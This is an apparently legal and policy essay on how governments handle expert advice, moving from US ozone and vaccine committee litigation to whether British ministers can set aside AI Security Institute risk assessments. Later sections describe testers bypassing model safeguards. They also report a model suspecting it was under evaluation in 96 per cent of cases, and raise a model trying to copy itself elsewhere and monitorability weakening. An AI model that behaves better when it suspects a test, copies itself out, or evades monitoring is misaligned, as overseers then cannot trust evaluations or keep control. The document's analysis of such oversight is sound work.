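Ozone forms near the ground when sunlight acts on exhaust fumes, and it irritates the lungs. In 2008 the agency lowered the limit from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million. The advisory committee had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, according to a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra. Lazarus (2013), a Harvard law professor, writes that the committee was unanimous and called the evidence for a limit no higher than 0.070 "overwhelming". Lisa Jackson, who became Administrator in 2009, also thought the 2008 limit too weak, but President Obama stopped her from changing it.

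The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld 0.075 as a limit for protecting health in *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). Some of the evidence of harm at lower levels came from experiments in which about thirty healthy adults exercised while breathing ozone at 0.060, and a few lost some lung function. The agency accepted these results but thought them too limited to justify a much lower limit. It was confident that ozone caused harm at 0.080 and less certain the further the level fell below that.

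The judges could not tell what kind of advice the committee had given. It might have reached a scientific conclusion that ozone at 0.070 would probably make people ill, in which case the agency would have needed to justify its doubts. Or it might have meant that a cautious regulator should go no higher than 0.070 because nobody could be sure, which is a judgment the Act leaves to the Administrator.

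Suppose the committee and the agency agree that, at a level of 0.072, between 0 and 2 per cent of children with asthma would have trouble breathing. A committee member who wants to rule out any harm will recommend 0.070, while an Administrator who will accept a small chance of harm can choose 0.075, even though they agree on the evidence.

The fine-particle rule failed at an earlier stage. The agency had not considered relevant studies when it set the annual limit, so it had not yet decided how much of the risk shown in those studies was acceptable.

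The ruling was nevertheless lenient to the agency. Even if an Administrator may choose how much risk to accept, the public needs to know how much he has accepted. The American Lung Association (2013) and other health groups asked for a rehearing, arguing that the agency had never explained its margin of safety. The court amended its opinion that December but still upheld the limit.

The agency lost on a separate ozone standard, meant to protect crops, trees and the rest of the environment. The committee wanted a limit on total exposure over a growing season, because damage to plants builds up, but the agency reused the health limit. According to Justia's *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the court sent this standard back because the agency had never determined how much protection the environment needed. An Administrator who relies on the freedom to choose an acceptable risk must first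 make that determination.

| Standard | The committee's advice | The agency's decision | The agency's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, yearly limit (2006) | 13 to 14 | 15 | Short-term studies matter only for the daily limit | Sent back |
| Ozone, health (2008) | 0.060 to 0.070 | 0.075 | The evidence of harm at lower levels is too uncertain | Upheld |
| Ozone, environment (2008) | A limit on exposure over a season | The same limit as for health | The health limit protects plants well enough | Sent back |

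The next time, in 2014, the committee was more explicit. It told the agency that the science supported a health limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and its policy advice was to set the limit below 0.070. The agency chose exactly 0.070, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that limit in 2019. When advisers label their policy views, an agency can reject those views more easily, but it has more trouble passing off a scientific disagreement as a matter of policy.

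### The new vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the federal government on vaccines since 1964. It reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which publishes schedules of recommended vaccines. These schedules have legal effects. For example, insurers must pay in full for vaccines that the committee recommends.

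On 27 May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a longstanding critic of vaccines, ordered the CDC to stop recommending covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not consult the committee. He removed all 17 of its members on 9 June and announced the first replacements two days later. Alan Johnson, by comparison, had dismissed only the chair of the British drugs council.

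The new committee voted for three changes that year:

- In June it recommended that manufacturers stop using thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, in flu vaccines.
- In September it recommended that patients, or their parents, decide about covid vaccines individually with a doctor or other health professional, instead of receiving them routinely.
- In December it voted by 8 to 3 for parents to decide individually on hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers had tested negative, including the dose given at birth.

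The CDC adopted all three. In January 2026 its acting director, Jim O'Neill, went further and cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven. President Trump had told the health department to bring the schedule closer to those of other developed countries. O'Neill acted on advice from the heads of three other federal health bodies and did not put the new schedule to the committee, even though Kennedy had by then chosen its members.

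### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, had sued with other medical groups in July 2025, and they later added the subsequent changes to their claim. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, ruled on whether to suspend the changes until a full trial. That depended mainly on whether the groups were likely to win. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, concluded that they would probably win their challenges to the January schedule and the new appointments.

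O'Neill's schedule was the simpler issue. Congress had tied private insurance, veterans' benefits and free vaccines for poorer children to the committee's recommendations. Murphy reasoned that these provisions would be pointless if the CDC could rewrite the schedule without the committee. Even if the CDC had that power, its decision was arbitrary and capricious because it had abandoned a decades-old practice and offered no explanation except that the president had asked for a new schedule.

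The government's lawyers had argued that the schedule was only advice, with no legal consequences that a court could review. Murphy quoted Kennedy's warning to doctors on social media that recommendations that differed from the CDC's list would not protect them from being sued. The lawyers also argued that the law left the schedule entirely to the government's discretion. The judge asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, and a government lawyer said it could not.

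On the appointments, Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it out of concern that the number of committees advising the government was growing and that the public knew little of their work. It requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and "the functions to be performed". In 2020, the federal appeals court in Boston had let scientists sue under this rule over an EPA policy that barred recipients of its grants from its advisory committees.

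Judge Murphy found that at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor. A management professor had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Murphy accepted that these members were experts in their own fields, but the committee's charter called for knowledge of immunisation, and he thought people without it could not represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts.

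He also looked at how Kennedy had chosen them. The department normally took about two years to fill places, with wide advertising, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. The new search took less than four months even on the most generous estimate. The government gave no reason for dropping the usual procedure, and it offered little evidence of the members' expertise beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

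Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of thirteen members and every vote the new committee had taken. He did not suspend the May 2025 order, because it was unclear whether a court could still review it. The committee then postponed its March meeting, as the trade magazine Medical Economics (2026) reported.

### The power to replace advisers

Murphy did not hold that Kennedy had acted unlawfully by removing the old members, and he did not reinstate them. The government has a good argument that the removals were lawful. Since 1839 the US Supreme Court has held that a power to appoint someone normally includes the power to remove them, unless Congress says otherwise. In June 2025 it applied this principle to the Preventive Services Task Force, a similar body whose recommendations also determine what insurers must cover free of charge, and held that the health secretary could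 dismiss its members at will.

There was also a democratic argument for removing the vaccine committee's members. President Biden's government had appointed all 17 of them, and the health department said the new government could not appoint a majority until 2028 unless it removed some. A president elected partly on a promise to change health policy might reasonably object to that. Kennedy also accused the members of conflicts of interest, but if only some members had conflicts, that would not usually require removing all of them.

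Administrations of both parties have replaced whole committees. In March 2021 Biden's EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the clean-air committee, saying his predecessors had politicised it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members Regan had appointed.

Murphy's ruling on balance is easier to dispute than his ruling on the January schedule. The 1972 Act sets no standard for measuring balance, and a federal appeals court in California held in 2008 that the requirement was too vague for courts to apply. Murphy judged balance against the committee's own charter and membership plan. That is a sensible way to hold a department to its promises, but a secretary can rewrite a plan, and in December 2025 the government had stopped requiring committees to have one.

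### The appeal

The government filed its *Defendants Notice of Appeal* (2026) on 29 April. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion for Stay* (2026), the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, not the ruling on the January schedule. In the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

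The appeal court heard the case on 6 October. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported for Reuters that the government wanted the order lifted so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said the committee could not meet because a court might block any new appointments too. Murphy had tried to avoid this problem by refusing to ban meetings or pick out individual members as unsuitable, so that the department could assemble a lawful committee itself. But he did not say how many vaccine experts would be enough, so Zorn's concern had some basis.

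The appeal judges seemed doubtful about the order. One of them said he could not tell what authority it was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Earlier in his ruling, Murphy discussed a law that lets courts postpone the effect of an agency's action. In his formal order, he cited that law when he suspended the schedule, but not when he suspended the appointments. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported since the hearing.

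After a setback in court, the president signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported. Courts cannot apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the president, but they can apply it to any agency that carries out his orders.

### Following advice from new advisers

Kennedy's dealings with the committee over covid vaccines show how a government can escape a duty to explain why it rejected expert advice. In May 2025 he changed the recommendation for children without asking the committee, so he could be asked why he had ignored his experts. By September the new committee had voted against routine covid vaccination. A law requiring him to explain departures from the committee's advice would then have had no effect, because he was no longer departing from it.

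The Clean Air Act does require the EPA to explain departures from its committee's advice, and changes to the committee have had a similar effect. In 2019 the clean-air committee was made up of the first Trump administration's appointees, and most of them advised keeping the yearly limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency kept it. After Regan replaced them, the new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and most of its members wanted between 8 and 10. The agency chose 9 in 2024. New studies published in the meantime account for some of the change. But each Administrator could say that he was following the advice of most of the committee, so neither had to explain a departure.

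A British minister who wanted to avoid publishing reasons under the Climate Change Act would benefit in the same way from a more agreeable committee. Replacing the advisers also takes evidence away from anyone challenging the decision in court. The fine-particle case succeeded largely because the judges could compare the committee's letters with the agency's reasons and see which points the agency had failed to answer. If the committee agrees with the agency, challengers have to find the gaps without its help.

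American law still requires an agency that changes its policy to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, even if its new advisers approve. The old committee's reports remain public, and a court can ask why the agency no longer accepts them. Staff scientists may also disagree with the new advice.

The requirement of balance is a more direct safeguard because it applies to the committee's membership. If Murphy's reading is right, it would have stopped Kennedy's replacements because too few of them knew about vaccines. It would do less to stop a secretary who spent a year on a proper search and then chose well-qualified people who mostly shared his views, with a few dissenters. Fixed terms that a secretary could not cut short would protect advisers better, but a new government would then have to work for years with a committee its opponents had chosen.

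## Setting aside an AI safety institute's risk assessment

A British minister who wants to reject a finding by the AI Security Institute faces far fewer legal obstacles than Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, did in bypassing a vaccine committee. No Act of Parliament appears to mention the Institute, and none obliges a minister to consult it, whereas Congress had tied insurance and other benefits to the vaccine committee's recommendations.

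### A division of the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government founded the Institute in 2023. In early 2025 the technology secretary changed its name from AI Safety Institute in a written statement to Parliament. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. A prime minister could close the Institute by announcement, whereas abolishing the Climate Change Committee would require Parliament's agreement.

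In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Institute's role was "to inform government decision making" and that it had tested more than 30 models (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to models because, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it has no legal power to make a company share one. The MPs' report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) agrees, and adds that the Institute "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

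The government's legislative programme for 2026 does not fill that gap. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted the omission in May. Two bills touch on AI, but neither seems to give the Institute a role. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health and energy, but ministers have promised only to review whether it should cover government services.

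In October 2025 a peer asked whether the Institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and the minister did not commit to any, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it passed such a law.

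The Institute can still be very influential. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The next day he quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs, called for international guardrails and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that the Institute published the letter at his request. By contrast, the Climate Change Committee has to publish its advice on carbon budgets whether or not the prime minister likes it.

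### Whether in-house advice counts

The Institute's staff are civil servants, and English courts often treat civil servants' work as the minister's own. In *Bushell* (1980), a dispute over a motorway inquiry, Lord Diplock said that the collective expertise of a department's officials counted as the minister's own. On that view, a minister who rejects the Institute's report is revising her own department's view, not overruling an outside adviser.

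That does not let her ignore the report. The planning officers in *Dover* worked for the council that overruled them, and the Supreme Court still expected the council to explain why it disagreed. The energy secretary lost the second case about his climate plans because his own officials had warned him that some policies might fail. In both cases the judges compared the decision with the advice, and it made no difference that the advisers were employees.

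*Bushell* can even work against the minister. Judges give ministers latitude on technical questions partly because departments employ experts, and the Institute contains much of the government's expertise on dangerous AI. A minister who rejects its conclusions can hardly rely on that expertise to defend her decision. She would need other specialists, perhaps at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security. The justice secretary won Karl Oakley's case with the help of in-house psychologists with whom he agreed.

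In-house advisers lose some protections. The *Principles of scientific advice to government*, which tell ministers to explain departures from independent scientific advice, do not apply to civil servants. A separate code requires civil servants to be objective, but they must also serve the government of the day, so the Institute could not campaign publicly against a minister's decision. It could not sue the minister either. The Ministerial Code tells ministers to give due weight to civil servants' advice, but the prime minister enforces it.

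The Institute's place in government may also affect how much weight a judge gives its findings. The Cabinet Office employs the people who test AI and also leads its adoption across the civil service. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role gave the prime minister an adviser who knew the tests well. But these ties make the Institute look less like the Parliamentary Ombudsman, whose findings judges protected partly because she had no stake in the result.

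The American equivalent has moved closer to its political leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said in November that the center's staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research.

### An invented approval

No court has decided a case about a minister who rejected the Institute's advice, so this analysis is based on analogies with cases about prisons, pensions and pesticides.

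Suppose a minister wants to add a new AI model to an online service that helps disabled people claim benefits. The model would answer questions and look up claimants' records. The Institute tests it and sends her a report with four main points:

1. Forty volunteers with basic programming skills used the model to attack a copy of a government network, and 18 got in. Of another forty who worked without the model, four got in.
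2. The Institute's testers bypassed the developer's safeguards within six hours.
3. If the model has access to live records, there is about a one in ten chance of a serious breach within a year.
4. The minister should keep the model away from live records until the developer has fixed the safeguards.

She approves the model with full access to the records. A claimant who uses the service learns of the report and goes to court.

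The claimant first needs a decision that a court can review, and the minister's approval very probably is one. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal reviewed South Wales Police's use of facial recognition after a challenge by a man who said the cameras had scanned him. Judges are less willing to review a purely commercial decision, such as which of two suppliers offers better value, but this approval also exposes claimants' medical details to a known risk.

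A company's own decision to release a model is different. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a peer said the Institute had found ways round the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models. The peer said these included flaws that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that the company had released "the model" regardless. The minister replied that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. Even if the peer was right, nobody could have sought judicial review of the release, because a private company made the decision and no minister had a specific legal power to stop it.

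No Act requires the benefits minister to license AI models, so she would rely on her department's general powers to run benefits and buy software. If the model decided claims as well as answering questions, she could also cite section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions. None of these powers refers to the Institute. After the Parole Board ruling of 2024, that makes it very difficult to argue that she needs cogent reasons for rejecting the Institute's findings.

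She did not have to consult the Institute either, although it had tested the model. She had to take reasonable steps to inform herself, and connecting an untested model to medical records might have been irrational, but another competent tester could have done the work. Data protection law is more specific and requires her department to assess the risks to claimants before it starts. If a high risk remains, the department must consult the data protection regulator, even though the regulator has never tested the model.

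Once she has the report, though, she cannot sensibly leave it out of that assessment. The police in *Bridges* lost partly because they had not checked whether their software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. If her department's assessment recorded no serious security risk, the benefits minister would be in a worse position than the police, because the Institute had already told her of one.

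It is less clear that the minister has to give reasons. *Doody* concerned individual prisoners' sentences and *Dover* a single development, so a judge would have to extend them to an approval that affects everyone who uses the service. The claimant's best argument would be that people cannot protect themselves if they do not know what she decided about the risk. Government policy also requires departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use with the public, including the risks. A court might hold the department to that policy, but a short entry about "appropriate safeguards" could satisfy it without mentioning the Institute.

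Finally, the claimant needs to show which parts of the report rest on a particular advantage. The volunteers' results and the failure of the safeguards clearly do, because the Institute ran the tests and the minister did not. The Institute's experience strengthens the point, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 systems, in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology.

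The estimate of one in ten is more open to dispute. It depends partly on how easily the model can help an attacker, which the Institute has studied, and partly on how the department has built its network, which the department may know better. The recommendation depends on how much a faster service is worth, which the Institute is no better placed to judge than the department.

### Four reasons for going ahead

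The table shows how four possible defences of the minister's approval would probably fare under the present law and under three stricter rules that Parliament or the courts could adopt. *Bradley* requires cogent reasons for rejecting findings, the Climate Change Act requires published reasons for departing from advice, and *Pfizer* requires reasons of a scientific level comparable to that of the advice.

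| Reason | Present law | *Bradley*-type rule | Climate Change Act-type rule | *Pfizer*-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The benefits outweigh the risk" | Survives | Survives | Survives if she publishes how she weighed them | Survives if she accepts the findings |
| "Other experts disagree" | Usually survives | Survives if they found something the Institute missed | Survives if she says who they are and where they differ | Survives if they are independent and their work is comparable and open to inspection |
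| "The tests do not reflect real use" | Survives with some evidence | Survives if the Institute had not already dealt with the point | Survives if she explains the difference | Survives only with good technical evidence |
| "We are not persuaded" | Doubtful | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The reason about benefits is the safest because it contradicts nothing in the report. The minister might say she accepts the one in ten estimate, but disabled people wait four months for a decision and the model would halve the wait. She would be rejecting only the recommendation, which a minister may do even under the *Bradley* line of cases if she acts rationally. A duty to publish her reasons would leave this lawful but make it much harder politically, since she would have to tell claimants how large a risk she was taking with their records.

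She would also have to comply with other laws, such as data protection law, which requires security measures appropriate to the risk even when the waiting list is long. She could not give this reason while also telling Parliament that the risk was negligible. Mark Spencer, the farming minister, had a similar problem when he called the risk to bees "sufficiently low" without explaining how certain he was of it.

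Disagreement among experts helps the minister only if it concerns the relevant question. A security firm might tell her, for example, that hackers can get the same help from models anyone can download. The AI Security Institute's own research gives this some support. It found that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So the minister could reasonably say that refusing this model would deny attackers its help for a few months at most.

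That answers the first finding well but the second poorly. A hacker using a different model would not get the access to benefits records that a weak chatbot could give. The firm would need to have examined the safeguards on the model she approved, and preferably would not work for its developer. Under the present law, a judge might still let her prefer a respected dissenter, as a judge did when the prison psychologists disagreed with other experts about Charles Smith. Under a *Pfizer*-type rule, the judge would want to see the firm's analysis.

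The argument about real use could be the best of the four or nearly worthless, depending on the work done to support it. The Institute might have tested the model alone, whereas the service would log every question, block computer code and lock out anyone who made repeated attempts. Ashworth Hospital relied on local facts of this kind when it departed from the national code on seclusion. The minister could also point to current testing conditions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with models before release.

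But a short test can miss dangers as well as exaggerate them, and listing protective measures does not prove that they work. The European Commission lost the cypermethrin case because it relied on measures to stop spray drift without showing that farmers could realistically stop it. The minister's simplest course would be to ask the Institute to attack the finished service for a fortnight. If the attacks fail, she will have new evidence that would satisfy any of the four rules. If she refuses the test because she expects the attacks to succeed, a judge may well call her approval irrational.

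A minister who says only "We are not persuaded" gives the court no reason to assess. After the banking case, her reason for disagreeing need not be cogent, but it must be rational. If she has no duty to give reasons, a bare refusal to agree is not automatically unlawful, and her officials' papers may show what she was thinking. If they show nothing, her decision is vulnerable. The House of Lords said in *Lonrho* (1989) that where the known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision, a judge may infer from a minister's silence that she had no rational reason. Eighteen successful attacks out of forty might be enough to support that inference.

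### When the model suspects a test

An actual assessment shows how difficult the argument about real use can become. On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. When the Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

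If such a model usually suspects a test, as the 96 per cent figure indicates, the test does not show what the model will do in an ordinary office. A minister who wanted to deploy it might cite this as grounds for disregarding the result, but whether she is free to do so depends on what the result was.

If the Institute reports that a model behaved well, a cautious minister could still refuse to approve it. A model that suspects a test has a reason to behave better than usual, so the good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the Institute instead reports that the model tried to copy itself to another computer, perhaps the model took the scenario for a game and would never do this in real use. But it may equally have misbehaved even though it thought somebody was watching, which is more alarming. This uncertainty is a much stronger reason for the minister to ask for more tests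 than to approve the model.

The 96 per cent figure also does not show that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. Only an experiment that varied how realistic the scenario looked could show whether it did. The figure would hardly matter in the invented case anyway, because the main finding is that eighteen volunteers broke into the network with the model's help, whatever the model believed about its situation. If the model gave them less help than it could have because it suspected a test, the real danger is greater than the Institute found.

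The letter to Burnham raises the same problem on a larger scale. He read out its conclusion that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though the Institute was "highly uncertain" about this (transcribed in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the Institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

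Burnham took the uncertainty as a reason to act. Another prime minister could take it as a reason to wait for better evidence, and an English court would very probably accept either choice. It would be less tolerant of a prime minister who misstated the advice, either by saying that the Institute had found no serious risk or by treating what the Institute said could happen as certain.

### Secret assessments

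Many of the Institute's findings would help criminals if it published them in full, so a claimant may never learn that a minister rejected one. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the Institute works with "the national security community", according to Parallel Parliament. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information from disclosure where secrecy is needed to protect national security. The Act also has a stricter exemption for anything that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies. This would probably cover any work the Institute did with the National Cyber Security Centre, because the Centre is part of GCHQ.

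The claimant also has little time, because a claim for judicial review must normally start within three months of the decision. A judge can extend this period for someone who could not have known about the report, but may be reluctant to do so if a million people already depend on the service.

Once a claim begins, the government has a duty of candour to disclose what the judge needs to decide the case fairly. This is how the women's pension campaigners discovered the research that their minister had not seen. Where disclosure would damage national security, ministers can ask for a closed hearing under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge then sees the secret papers, and so does a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, who represents the claimant's interests but generally cannot discuss the papers with the claimant after reading them. A special advocate who is not an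 engineer may find it hard to spot flaws in a test of an AI model, and cannot easily ask the claimant's experts.

Ministers also get more latitude when they assess threats to national security. In *Begum* (2021), about a woman who had joined Islamic State and wanted to return to Britain to challenge the loss of her citizenship, the Supreme Court held that judges must respect the home secretary's assessment of the danger, partly because the home secretary answers to Parliament and has specialist advisers. A minister who overrules the government's AI specialists can still rely on accountability to Parliament but not easily, if at all, on having specialist advice. The minister must also do more than mention national security. In the *GCHQ* case of 1984, the House of Lords required evidence that security was the real reason for banning trade unions at the agency, although it accepted the evidence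 the government gave.

Companies also have secrets to protect. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. If the Institute depends on companies' goodwill, it may have to promise them confidentiality, and a minister could then say she is not free to explain why she disagrees with its report.

Secrecy can justify leaving the testers' method out of a published statement, but it seldom justifies leaving out the minister's decision. The statement can say that testers got past the safeguards in six hours, and that the minister accepted the risk, without explaining how they did it.

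### Brussels, Canberra and Seoul

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission chooses the members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI companies. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publicly declare their interests. No British law gives the Institute's staff comparable protection.

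Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it.

The Act says that the Commission "may" act on an alert, so it does not have to, and Article 90 does not require it to publish reasons for doing nothing. *Pfizer* might help a challenger if the Commission took a formal decision that contradicted the panel, for example that a model the panel thought dangerous did not need restricting. If the Commission simply did not act on the alert, there might be no decision to challenge, and EU courts rarely let private parties force the Commission to use a discretionary power.

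South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. This makes the institute's existence a little more secure and gives a Korean court a statement of its purpose to cite. But the provision does not appear to oblige a minister to consult the institute or respond to its findings. Despite its basis in statute, the institute therefore seems to have no more legal power over a minister than Britain's Institute has.

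Australia's institute is younger and, like the British one, sits within a government department without an Act of its own. The AI Security Institute agreed with it in May 2026 to share research and work on evaluation methods. An Australian challenging a minister might still start from a better position than a British claimant, because a 1977 Act on judicial review lets people affected by many federal decisions demand a written statement of the findings, evidence and reasons. This right covers only decisions made under legislation, so it might not apply if a minister bought a model under an ordinary contract. Still, the Act suggests that a general right to reasons could help a body that advises on AI more than a clause that only establishes the body.

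### Proposals for a duty to respond

British proposals have mostly concerned companies. The peer who complained about Anthropic wanted the Institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the law, including access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop a deployment. The list does not include a duty on ministers to answer the Institute. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether the government was considering new statutory requirements, but she too was asking about the companies (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

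The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that the campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to adopt, goes further towards regulating ministers' reasons. It would ban the development of AI able to overpower the British state and require the home secretary to prescribe precautions for developers of less powerful systems, having regard to the best available scientific evidence. Before making the rules, she would have to lay a statement before Parliament setting out the dangers she had in mind, how each precaution would reduce them, and the evidence that the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary. She would have to review the statement at least every six months.

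This would require far more detailed reasoning than the Climate Change Act does. But the draft never names the Institute, so a home secretary could meet the duty without mentioning its findings, unless they were so obviously part of the best evidence that no reasonable minister would leave them out. Clause 29 would let her order a company to stop a dangerous activity, and she would have to state the evidence for the order. If the Institute warned her and she gave no order, the clause would not require her to explain why, although that is when somebody worried about ministers ignoring warnings would most want an explanation.

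A duty modelled on the Climate Change Act could close the gap. Parliament might require the Institute to publish its main findings on any model a department plans to use with sensitive records, and require a minister who goes ahead against its recommendation to publish her reasons. ControlAI's draft would let ministers put sensitive material from a yearly report on international risks into a restricted annex. A similar annex could go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret papers.

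The most common objection to such duties is delay, and it has some force because an AI model can be out of date within months. In June 2026, according to a peer in the Lords debate, the US government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users from two models. A British minister who had to act that fast would not have time to exchange letters with an institute first. But a duty to publish reasons need not hold up the decision, since the reasons could follow it, just as ministers can already make urgent benefit regulations and send them to the Social Security Advisory Committee afterwards. The greater danger may be that the minister's response comes too late to matter, as the government's replies to the Climate Change Committee and the drugs council sometimes have.

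The objection about litigation is harder to dismiss. Claimants can challenge published reasons in court, as campaigners have done with the government's climate plans. Ministers might respond with long statements that lawyers had drafted to be safe rather than clear. Companies might also share fewer models if a bad report could end up in court, which would be a serious loss because the Institute cannot compel them to share. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the Institute a right of access at the same time, but Reynolds would answer that companies might then keep their best models out of Britain.

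The committee of MPs wrote that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The Institute's staff are unelected and, unlike the Climate Change Committee, have no statutory duty to consider jobs, public spending or the people who would benefit from a faster service. If ministers found it too troublesome to disagree with them, the staff would in effect be making policy. Nobody knows how far the duty to explain has had that effect on carbon budgets.

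A narrow duty would answer much of this objection. It could cover only findings about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, leaving the minister to decide whether the service is worth the risk. In the invented case, she would have to say whether she accepted that 18 of the 40 volunteers got in and that the safeguards failed within six hours. She could still approve the model and defend that choice in Parliament.

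Ministers could avoid even a narrow duty by not asking for a report, or by asking for the advice in conversation. The Institute would need the right to begin an assessment itself and publish the result. The Climate Change Act gives its Committee this right by setting fixed dates for its advice. The Institute would also need some security against abolition. Dunlop criticised Burnham in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* for breaking up the technology department three years after its creation. A prime minister who can move the Institute between departments in a week can also merge it with the team that promotes AI, and a duty to answer it would then be worth very little.
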